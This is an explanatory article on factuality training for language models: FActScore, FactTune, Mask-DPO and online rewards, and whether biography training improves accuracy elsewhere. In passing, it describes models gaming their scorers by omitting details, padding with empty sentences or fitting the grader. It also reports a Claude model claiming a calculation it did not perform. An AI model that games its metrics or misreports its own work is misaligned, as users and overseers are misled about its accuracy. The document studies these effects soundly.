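# Whether training language models to write accurate biographies makes them accurate on other subjects

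## Why biographies are used to test accuracy, and what carrying over would mean

Factuality training is a group of methods for reducing the number of false claims a large language model makes. A large language model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next piece of text, and writes by repeating that prediction. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and researchers call the plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In factuality training, the model writes several answers to the same question, an automatic fact-checker scores each one, and a training algorithm, often direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

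Much of this research has language models write short biographies. Most people who use a language model also ask it about other subjects, such as drugs, wars and software, and it is not obvious that training on the lives of well-known people makes those answers more accurate.

### How a model comes to state false details about a person

Language models make factual errors partly because of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace. A model that almost always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would almost always be right, but pre-training would penalise it heavily whenever the training text worded the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and many cities, including wrong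 ones, gets a much smaller penalty. When this model writes, it samples from all those possibilities, so some of its answers are wrong.

Personal details are especially exposed to this because nothing predicts them. A name gives no clue to a birthday, so a model can only have picked the date up from text that states it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound for such arbitrary facts. For birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates, it reads:

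err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, N is the number of training examples, and sr is the share of those examples that contain a fact appearing only once in the training data. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text, and is usually small after pre-training. Of the two middle terms, 2/364 is about half a percentage point, and the other shrinks towards zero as N grows. So if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

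Later training could teach a model to decline, but it often encourages guessing instead. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, and a model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found two further causes: rewards that favour longer, more detailed answers, and training on facts that are new to the model.

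There is also some evidence of what goes wrong inside a model when it is asked about a person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and makes the model decline to answer. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses this circuit. An unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves it active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The finding concerns only one model, and the tools used capture only a fraction of its computation.

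### Why researchers chose biographies

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure that much of this work relies on and explained why they tested it on biographies. Statements about a life are mostly specific and not open to debate. Wikipedia covers public figures reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself. People also vary widely in nationality, profession and fame, so one kind of prompt gives a broad sample. Even a short biography contains many claims to check, and ChatGPT's averaged about 35 in roughly 155 words. Lin and colleagues add that training on biographies only has to improve accuracy, whereas a general assistant must also be helpful and safe.

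These are reasons of convenience in measurement, and good ones. Neither group argues that mistakes about people resemble mistakes about medicine or engineering.

The risk of defamation suits, which a wrong date for a treaty would not bring, could also by itself lead a developer to train on people first. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit over answers from Google's former chatbot Bard, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

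### How FActScore works

FActScore estimates factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source of evidence supports. The automatic version has four steps.

1. **Split.** A language model breaks each sentence into atomic claims, short statements that each hold one piece of information. (Min and colleagues call them atomic facts.)
2. **Retrieve.** A search program picks five passages from the person's English Wikipedia article.
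3. **Check.** A second language model receives the passages and one claim, with the question "True or False?", and its reply decides whether the claim counts as supported.
4. **Take the share.** The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

A model's FActScore is the average of these shares over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out of the average.

Suppose an engineer, invented for this example, has a Wikipedia article, and a model writes this about him: "Marten Oskeld, born on 12 March 1931 in Aarhus, was a Danish engineer who designed the Velling Bridge, which opened in 1968. He studied in Copenhagen, won the Lindeberg Prize in 1974 and had two daughters."

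| Atomic claim | The article | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Oskeld was born on 12 March 1931 | gives 12 March 1934 | no |
| He was born in Aarhus | agrees | yes |
| He was Danish | agrees | yes |
| He was an engineer | agrees | yes |
| He designed the Velling Bridge | agrees | yes |
| The Velling Bridge opened in 1968 | agrees | yes |
| He studied in Copenhagen | agrees | yes |
| He won the Lindeberg Prize | agrees | yes |
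| He won the prize in 1974 | gives 1979 | no |
| He had two daughters | has nothing on children | no |

The article supports seven of the ten claims, so the answer scores 70%. The daughters may well exist, but a claim the article leaves out counts the same as one it contradicts. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims by ChatGPT about little-known people and found support for three elsewhere on the web.

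The procedure assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the scorer, restates these assumptions. Under the second, a wrong prize year lowers the score of Oskeld's biography as much as a wrong profession would.

The score also ignores recall, meaning how much of what matters the answer includes. If the model left out the three unsupported details, the biography would score 100%, even though the model had learned nothing new about Oskeld. Adding an eleventh claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected score from 7/10 to (7 + p)/11, which is an improvement only if p is above 0.7. Used as a reward, factual precision therefore favours leaving out whatever is less certain than the rest of the answer, whereas an exam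 with no penalty for errors rewards any guess. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

### What the original validation found

Min and colleagues had freelancers label the claims in biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Two people labelled the same text for a tenth of the material, and they agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. The researchers traced about 70% of the disagreements to real doubt over whether Wikipedia supported the claim. So even biographies meet the first assumption only approximately.

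Checking a biography by hand cost $4, which made an automatic scorer attractive and makes one necessary for training on thousands of answers. Human checkers found factual precision of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and in all three systems claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. These results date from 2023 and don't indicate the error rates of current models.

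The automatic scorer's reported error, below two percentage points, is the gap between its average scores and the human ones, using the best version of the scorer for each system. One version came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but missed PerplexityAI's by 9.9. Results were weaker on single claims. The researchers measured how well a scorer picked out unsupported claims with F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms into one number, with 100 as perfect. The best version reached 87.5 on InstructGPT's text and only 65.8 on PerplexityAI's.

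This may not matter much for ranking whole systems, since mistakes in both directions cancel over many biographies. It matters more in training, which compares two answers to the same prompt, because mistakes are less likely to cancel over the few dozen claims in each answer.

The paper reports one small trial outside biographies, with ten prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise research papers on language processing. The automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%. Min and colleagues took this as a sign that the method could extend to other subjects, but asked for larger tests, since ten prompts are too few to show whether a scorer works equally well on every subject.

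### Four kinds of carrying over

Tian and colleagues trained language models on biographies of 288 well-known people and tested them on 125 others, with prompts such as "Write me a paragraph biography of Mary Wollstonecraft." A test can differ from that training in what its questions are about (a subject shift), in the form of answer it asks for (a format shift), in both, or in neither, which gives four kinds of carrying over.

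| The gain carries over to | Example of a test prompt |
|---|---|
| other people | a paragraph biography of someone absent from the training set |
| other subjects in the same format | "Write me a paragraph about the Treaty of Utrecht" |
| other formats about people | "In which year did Mary Wollstonecraft die?" |
| other subjects and other formats at once | "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" |

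The stroke question comes from a separate set of medical questions by Tian and colleagues. It asks about one aspect of a condition, while a biography prompt asks for an overview of a life. Researchers usually call a test on new people in-domain and a test on a different kind of prompt out-of-domain, but they define these terms differently, so readers can't tell much from the label alone about how far a test differs from the training.

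Accuracy on new people is the least demanding result, but it is not trivial. ChatGPT's accuracy dropped sharply on rare names, which suggests that a gain measured on celebrities could be quite different for people the training text barely mentions. A failure is hardest to interpret when the test changes both subject and format, because either change could be the cause. Finding out which one requires a test that changes only one of them.

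Whether to expect accuracy to carry over to other subjects depends on what the training teaches. A model that learns to omit details it is unsure of could apply that habit just as usefully to the dates of treaties, but if it only learns to include fewer birth dates and prizes in biographies, its accuracy on other subjects won't improve. Kalai and colleagues also distinguish errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from errors a model copies from its training text, such as common misconceptions. A model may be quite certain of a misconception about medicine, in which case a habit of omitting uncertain details would not remove it.

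### Factual precision, honesty and calibration

A model with higher factual precision is not necessarily more honest. Honesty means asserting only what the model takes to be true, as far as its internal signals or its answers to repeated questions reveal that. If Oskeld was born in 1934 but every text about him in the training data said 1931, a model that repeated 1931 would be honest but wrong, while the fact-checker would reward a model that picked 1934 at random. Anthropic describes a related case in which Claude, asked for the cosine of a large number, claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. A comparison with Wikipedia cannot detect this kind of failure because it covers only the finished text.

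Calibration is a match between confidence and accuracy. On days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which are much simpler than a paragraph of connected claims.

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Tian and colleagues imagine a model that gives probability 0.7 to 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year and 0.3 to 1953. If those probabilities are calibrated and the model samples its answer from them, it is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so it states a wrong year 42% of the time. If it always gave the likelier year, it would be right 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid all errors and still be badly calibrated by their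 measure. It would answer a fixed list of questions correctly and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so its probabilities would be nothing like those of ordinary text.

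## How a model is trained on fact-checked answers

Tian and colleagues call their method factuality tuning and the models it produces FactTune. The scoring is automatic, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The scorer is used only during training, and afterwards the model answers without consulting any source. The experiments used Llama-1 7B and Llama-2 7B, two openly available models from Meta, each with about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

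### From ten biographies to 45 pairs

Training starts with the prompt for one person, say Mary Wollstonecraft. The model samples ten short biographies of her, so they differ in wording and often in facts. FActScore then scores each biography's factual precision against Wollstonecraft's Wikipedia article.

Next, a program compares each pair of biographies of the same person and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the training set of 288 people yields 288 × 45 = 12,960 pairs, minus those with tied scores. The medical training set has six questions about each of 150 common conditions, and six answers to each question. Six answers make 15 pairs, so this set yields up to 150 × 6 × 15 = 13,500 pairs.

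The count of 12,960 pairs overstates the amount of training data, because the pairs come from only 2,880 biographies. Each biography appears in up to nine pairs, so one mistake by the fact-checker can reverse several comparisons. A reversal is more likely when two scores are close, and the procedure keeps every pair whose scores differ, even slightly.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the model to imitate all the sampled answers, accurate or not. The resulting model writes paragraphs in the right form and serves as the baseline for measuring the effect of later training on preference pairs.

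### The DPO loss

DPO turns each pair into a number called the loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss smaller. For a prompt x with a preferred answer a and a less accurate answer b, the formula is:

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ) ]

- π(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of answer a after prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of all the successive pieces of text in a.
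- π₀ is the reference model, a copy of the model from just before DPO that stays fixed.
- log is the natural logarithm. The log of π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) is positive if a has become more likely since DPO began and negative if it has become less likely.
- β is a positive constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference model. A larger β keeps it closer. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.1.
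- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all pairs in the training set.

The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward r, and answer a beats answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). DPO replaces r with β log(π/π₀), so it doesn't require training a separate model to predict rewards.

Suppose Wikipedia supports 8 of the 10 claims in biography A and 12 of the 20 claims in biography B, which is about the same person. A scores 80% and B scores 60%, because the scorer counts only the share of claims that are supported. B has four more supported claims than A, but also six more unsupported ones. A reader who could check the details might still prefer B.

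At the start of DPO, the model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logs are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose a small update raises the log-probability of A by 1 and lowers that of B by 1. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is 0.550, the loss falls to 0.598.

Once the pair exists, the calculation uses only which answer scored higher, not the scores of 80% and 60%, so a one-point lead counts as much as a 50-point lead. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If A's log-probability had fallen by 1 and B's by 3, the loss would still be 0.598, even though both answers would be less likely than before. The update also acts on B as a whole, so it makes B's 12 true claims less likely along with its eight false ones.

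### Scoring answers by their agreement

FActScore needs a reference text, which many subjects lack. Tian and colleagues therefore built a second scorer that uses the consistency of the model's own answers. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, first turns each claim in an answer into a specific question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would be too vague, because the answer could also be a sport. Llama-1 7B then answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".

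The invented biography of the engineer Marten Oskeld gave his birth year as 1931, while his Wikipedia article gave 1934. If 12 of the 20 answers give 1931, five give 1934 and three give 1929, one version of the method, FactTune-MC (for maximum confidence), scores the claim as the share of the largest group, 12/20 = 0.60. The other version, FactTune-EC (for expected confidence), adds up the squared shares, 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. The biography's score is the average of its claims' scores, and pairing and DPO then proceed as before.

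Neither version uses the year that the biography states. A biography that puts Oskeld's birth in 1929 gets the same 0.60 for this detail as one that gives 1931 or 1934. The score measures how consistently the model answers the question, so training on it rewards the model for including details on which its answers agree. Tian and colleagues intended this, because they wanted answers built from questions that the model is likely to get right. The weakness is that a claim gets a perfect score if all 20 answers repeat the same misconception.

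A version that uses less compute skips the questions and resamples the names in the text directly. Llama-1's biographies reached 74.2% factual precision with this version, compared with 81.9% with the questions.

### FactTune's results within one subject

Tian and colleagues tested the models on 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training sets. FactTune-FS means training on FActScore's pairs. In every row that involves DPO, the training and test questions came from the same subject. The claim counts are averages per answer.

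| Model | Biographies: true / false claims | Precision | Medical: true / false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 69.6% | 10.0 / 6.9 | 60.0% |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.5 / 3.7 | 81.2% | 12.6 / 4.2 | 74.6% |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 9.7 / 2.4 | 81.9% | 11.5 / 5.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
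| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat, FactTune-FS | 20.0 / 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 / 6.2 | 66.7% |

The method works when a model is trained and tested on the same subject. FactTune-FS produced fewer false claims and more true ones than SFT alone, on both subjects and with both base models. The score measures the share of claims that are true, so a model could also raise it by writing less. FactTune-MC had some of this effect on biographies, where Llama-1 made 63% fewer false claims but also 28% fewer true ones.

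The abstract reports an error rate 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. Llama-2-Chat is the chatbot version of Llama-2 that Meta trained on human preferences. The medical figure agrees with the table, where the error rate falls from 38.1% to 19.1%. On biographies, the error rate falls from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47% (10.6/22.6). The share of errors that remained is 53% (12.0/22.6), so the abstract seems to give that share as the reduction by mistake. Tian and colleagues' 2023 preprint used other data, and the two percentages in its abstract do match the reductions in its table.

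Even the corrected figure compares two models with different training histories. FactTune-FS on Llama-2 writes only the kind of answer it was trained on, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. The last two rows of the table, where DPO started from Llama-2-Chat itself, better indicate how the method would affect a chatbot. The chatbot's error rate fell by 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions. Tian and colleagues also tested the tuned chatbot on the subject it had not been trained on, and the gains were smaller.

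Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so the models might have learned to score well on it without becoming more accurate. To check this, they paid people to count the errors in 25 answers from each of the Llama-1 models.

| | SFT only | FactTune-FS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human raters | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
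| Medical, human raters | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The human raters confirmed a large improvement on both subjects. Their estimate of the improvement agreed with FActScore's on biographies, but on medical questions FActScore's was almost ten points higher. With 25 answers per model, this is only weak evidence that FActScore behaves differently outside biographies. The preprint reports the same eight percentages, although its training and test sets were different, so the raters may have judged an earlier round of models than the one in the results above.

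Tuning for accuracy sometimes made the style worse. When GPT-4 compared the fluency of 100 samples with that of the SFT model, it preferred FactTune-FS in only 33% of cases, but FactTune-MC in 75%. Tian and colleagues describe the tuned answers as somewhat terser. The tuned answers also still contained errors. In a sample biography of the director Greta Gerwig, the FactTune-FS model gave her an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, when she was actually nominated for writing and directing it.

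### Why the model's own answers make better training data

To teach a model to prefer accurate answers, it seems sensible to use the most accurate ones available, such as those a model writes when given Wikipedia passages. Lin and colleagues tried this on Llama-2 7B in a pilot study for FLAME, their method for training general assistants. They took 500 people of varying fame, used five as worked examples in the prompt, and had the model write ten biographies of each of the other 495. They tested it on the 183 people from the original FActScore study.

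Without fine-tuning, the model scored 39.1% on FActScore. It scored 55.4% when its prompt included retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues then trained two models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), and tested both without passages.

| Source of the training answers | FActScore after SFT | FActScore after DPO | True / false claims after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
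| The model's own biographies, with FActScore choosing the better of each pair | 37.9% | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| Biographies written with passages, preferred over those written without | 35.7% | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Llama-2 became less accurate when trained on the more accurate, passage-assisted answers than when trained on answers it wrote unaided. DPO on the passage-assisted answers raised its false claims per biography from 22.0 before fine-tuning to 34.9. Lin and colleagues blame the unfamiliar facts in those answers. Training makes the model more likely to state such details, but it can't learn thousands of separate facts from a few examples each, so training teaches it to state details it hasn't learned. By contrast, both answers in a self-written pair draw on what the model learned before fine-tuning, so the preference can only shift it between things it might have written anyway.

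In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and questions on a wide range of topics. They graded answers by the share of sentences without errors, and the model scored 49.2% before DPO. Training with preferred answers written from a reference document lowered the score to 39.4%, while training on pairs the model wrote itself raised it to 77.5%. They attribute the drop instead to the preferred and rejected answers coming from different prompts. This is hard to separate from the effect of unfamiliar facts, because those facts come from the prompt with the document.

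Unaided answers from another model are less harmful. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama on pairs written by InternLM2-7B, a model of similar size, it still improved, to 59.4%. Tian and colleagues' Llama-2 models improved a great deal, and they too were apparently trained on another model's text, since Llama-1 7B is the only source named for the training answers.

Lin and colleagues' successful version gained only 2.5 points over the untrained model, or 3.7 over SFT, whereas FactTune-FS gained 19 points over SFT on the same base model. The choice of people probably explains some of the difference. Tian and colleagues used well-known individuals, about whom a small model can make more true claims. For an obscure person, all ten biographies may be mostly wrong, in which case the preferred one is only slightly more accurate than the others.

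### Mask-DPO: leaving true sentences out of the penalty

Ordinary DPO makes the true claims in a rejected answer less likely and the false claims in a preferred answer more likely. Gu and colleagues changed the loss to prevent both. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels every sentence of every answer as correct or incorrect. For each question, Llama writes 32 answers, and those with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences form the pair. The loss then becomes:

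L = −E[ log σ( β M(a) − β M(b) ) ]

M(a) = the sum of log(π(s|x, s₀) / π₀(s|x, s₀)) over the correct sentences s of a

M(b) = the same sum over the incorrect sentences of b

Here s₀ stands for all the sentences before s in the answer. The terms for all the sentences would add up to the log ratios of ordinary DPO, but the mask drops some of these terms. A sentence whose term is dropped is still part of the context for later sentences.

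Suppose that, in the earlier pair, A has five sentences and B has ten, with two claims per sentence. A's two false claims are in one sentence, and B's eight are in four. Suppose also that the update raises the log-probability of each sentence in A by 0.2 and lowers that of each sentence in B by 0.1. Ordinary DPO counts every sentence, for a gain of 1 and a drop of 1, so its loss is 0.598, as before. Mask-DPO counts only A's four correct sentences, a gain of 0.8, and B's four incorrect ones, a drop of 0.4. The expression inside σ is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.12, and the loss is 0.635. Changing the log-probabilities of the other seven sentences would not lower this loss.

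Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics and tested on 177 questions about other topics. These results come from the same kind of question as the training:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Precision (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| after DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| after DPO with the mask | 77.5% | 25.6% |

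The mask raised the model's score by nine points on ANAH-v2 and two on FActScore. ANAH-v2 had labelled the training data, so its larger figure may partly reflect how well the model learned to produce text that ANAH-v2 rates highly, a risk that Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The two scales also measure different things, so their points are not directly comparable. Both scores rose with the mask, which suggests that it helps, but by an uncertain amount.

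Working with whole sentences also rewards things other than truth. ANAH-v2 has a category for sentences without any facts, and Gu and colleagues count these as correct. If six of an answer's ten sentences are correct, it scores 60%, but adding five sentences of empty introduction and encouragement would raise its score to 11 out of 15, or 73%. When such an answer is preferred over another, training makes its empty sentences more likely too. However, the trained model did not pad its answers overall. It wrote 709 sentences on the test questions, compared with the untrained model's 937, with more correct sentences and far fewer incorrect ones.

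Sentence length also affects the score, because one error makes a whole sentence incorrect. Seven of the ten claims in Oskeld's biography were supported, but it would score zero by this measure because both of its sentences contained at least one error. Shorter sentences would have separated the true claims from the false ones and earned a higher score for the same information.

### An online reward for precision, detail and relevance

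FactTune and Mask-DPO are offline methods, which collect and score a fixed set of answers and then train the model on it. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as it improves, and each one needs a score immediately. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used online reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they also taught to write out its reasoning before each answer. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. Running VeriScore's steps in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

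For every prompt, the model writes four answers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the distance. The size of a win therefore counts, as it does not in DPO. The reward is:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

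- F is the number of claims that the search results support, and T is the number of all verifiable claims in the answer.
- J is 1 if a language model acting as judge prefers the answer to one by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.
- λ and μ are the weights of detail and relevance.
- An answer that breaks the required format of reasoning followed by answer gets −1 instead.

Biography A, with eight supported claims out of ten, scores 8/11 = 0.727 on the first term, and B, with 12 out of 20, scores 12/21 = 0.571. The second term is only slightly higher for B, because the logarithm grows more slowly as claims accumulate. At λ = 0.1, the highest weight that Chen and colleagues report, it is 0.220 for A and 0.256 for B. B would need a λ above 0.42 to overtake A on these two terms. If the judge's verdict favoured B and not A, a μ of 0.1 would add 0.1 to B's reward, but A would still be ahead,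 by 0.947 to 0.928.

The 1 in T + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also slightly rewards length. An answer with one true claim scores 1/2, while one with 50 true claims scores 50/51. Adding an eleventh claim to A raises its expected score if the claim is more than 72.7% likely to be right, whereas the threshold would be 80% under plain precision.

Chen and colleagues compared different weights on six sets of questions, one of which asks for biographies. The win rate in this table is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged better than the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in helpfulness.

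| Reward terms in use | λ | μ | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
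| all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The highest precision came with the lowest win rate because the model had added general statements that were true but irrelevant. The relevance term corrected this but lowered precision by about six points. It also introduced a bias toward the judge's preferences, and the judge during training was the same small model that Chen and colleagues started from. GPT-4o judged the final comparison, which makes it less likely that the higher win rate reflects only the small model's preferences.

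The abstract describes a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance, but the main model in the results has λ set to zero. Its answers nevertheless contained 23% more true claims than the untrained model's. The introduction's warning that rewarding precision alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed is also hard to reconcile with the table, where precision alone raised the number of true claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The implicit length reward in T + 1 may be part of the reason.

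Online training alone doesn't explain the gain in precision either. Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO on the same base model, with one pair of answers per question. The two answers had to differ by more than ten percentage points in precision and by no more than 10% in length, a rule that would have excluded A and B. The resulting model reached 67.8% precision, practically the same as the main online model's 68.1%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, against 54.4%. The DPO pairs included no judgement of relevance, so the comparison can't show whether the better win rate came from online training or from the extra term in the reward. All of these figures come from automatic scorers, and the study included no human fact-checking.

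## Models trained only on biographies and tested on other subjects

Two experiments trained language models only on biographies and then tested them on other questions. Tian and colleagues reported the smaller one in a single row of a table. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger one, which used five training algorithms and three kinds of unfamiliar question. Both experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023), and the larger one also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). Biography training made long answers on other subjects slightly more accurate in both experiments, but it made short answers about people and related topics less accurate.

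### From biographies to medical questions and back

Tian and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on biographies and another on medical questions, using FActScore to choose the preferred answers for both. They tested both copies on the same 125 people and 100 medical conditions as their other models, with one question per condition. The claim counts are again averages per answer.

| Training | Biographies: true / false claims | Precision | Medical: true / false claims | Precision |
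|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.41 / 6.30 | 77.4% | 9.61 / 6.69 | 61.9% |
| on biographies | 20.02 / 4.38 | 82.1% | 11.56 / 6.66 | 63.5% |
| on medical questions | 21.06 / 5.45 | 79.6% | 11.94 / 6.21 | 66.7% |

Biography training raised precision on medical questions by 1.6 points, a third of the 4.8 points gained from medical training. Medical training raised precision on biographies by 2.2 points, just under half of the 4.7 points gained from biography training. Tian and colleagues conclude that factuality training generalizes across datasets.

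The medical result looks less reassuring in the claim counts, because after biography training the model made almost two more true claims per medical answer but just as many false ones. A patient would still see as many errors, in longer answers. Even medical training removed only about one false claim for every two answers. A medical claim counts as true only if GPT-3.5 judges it relevant to the question, so some of the increase in true claims may come from answers staying closer to the question.

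The model trained on medical questions did better on biographies because it made 13% fewer false claims about people and nearly as many true ones. The medical training set may have helped because it was more varied, with 900 different questions compared with 288 near-identical requests for a biography, but the experiment did not test this.

The figure of one third also depends on the method of averaging. The precision figures appear to average the share of true claims in each answer, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. Dividing the average number of true claims by the average number of all claims gives 59.0% for the untrained model, 63.4% after biography training and 65.8% after medical training. By that calculation, biography training achieved two thirds of the gain from medical training. When the models were tested on biographies, medical training achieved just under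 half of the gain from biography training by both methods.

Tian and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that claims are independent and equally likely to be true. With 100 answers of about 17 claims each, the standard error of a model's precision would be √(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,700), or 1.2 percentage points, and that of the difference between two models would be about 1.7. The 95% interval for the gain on medical questions would then run from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.9, so the true effect of biography training could be zero or as large as that of medical training. Errors that cluster in particular answers would widen the interval, and asking both models the same questions could narrow it. On the same assumptions, the interval for the gain on biographies runs from 0.2 to 4.2 points, so chance is a less likely explanation there.

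These gains look modest next to other results in the same table. DoLa, which changes how a model picks each word and requires no factuality training, raised precision on biographies to 79.3%, practically the same as medical training did. On medical questions, biography training with FActScore (63.5%) did about as well as medical training that used the model's own confidence as the score (62.7% for FactTune-MC and 63.9% for FactTune-EC).

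Human raters did not check any of the cross-trained models.

### Five algorithms and three unfamiliar tests

Yuan and colleagues took names from a list of popular people published by the polling company YouGov. They used Tian and colleagues' method to build preference pairs from biographies of these people, producing 2,730 pairs for Llama-2 and 2,777 for Llama-3. Each set was about a fifth the size of Tian and colleagues' biography set. Each model was trained on pairs made from biographies it had written itself, whereas the pairs in the FactTune experiments apparently came from Llama-1.

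The five algorithms were DPO and four alternatives to it.

- RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization) replaces DPO's loss with max(0, 1 − z), where z is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. A pair stops affecting the model once z reaches 1, whereas under DPO its effect shrinks but never disappears.
- IPO (identity preference optimization) pulls the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target, to keep the model from overfitting the pairs.
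- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) rewards or penalises each answer separately, depending on whether it is marked desirable.
- CPO (contrastive preference optimization) drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the preferred answer.

Yuan and colleagues used simplified versions of RSO and KTO. They tested every model on biographies of 44 new people and on three sets of other questions, which they call FAVA, FPQA and KUQA.

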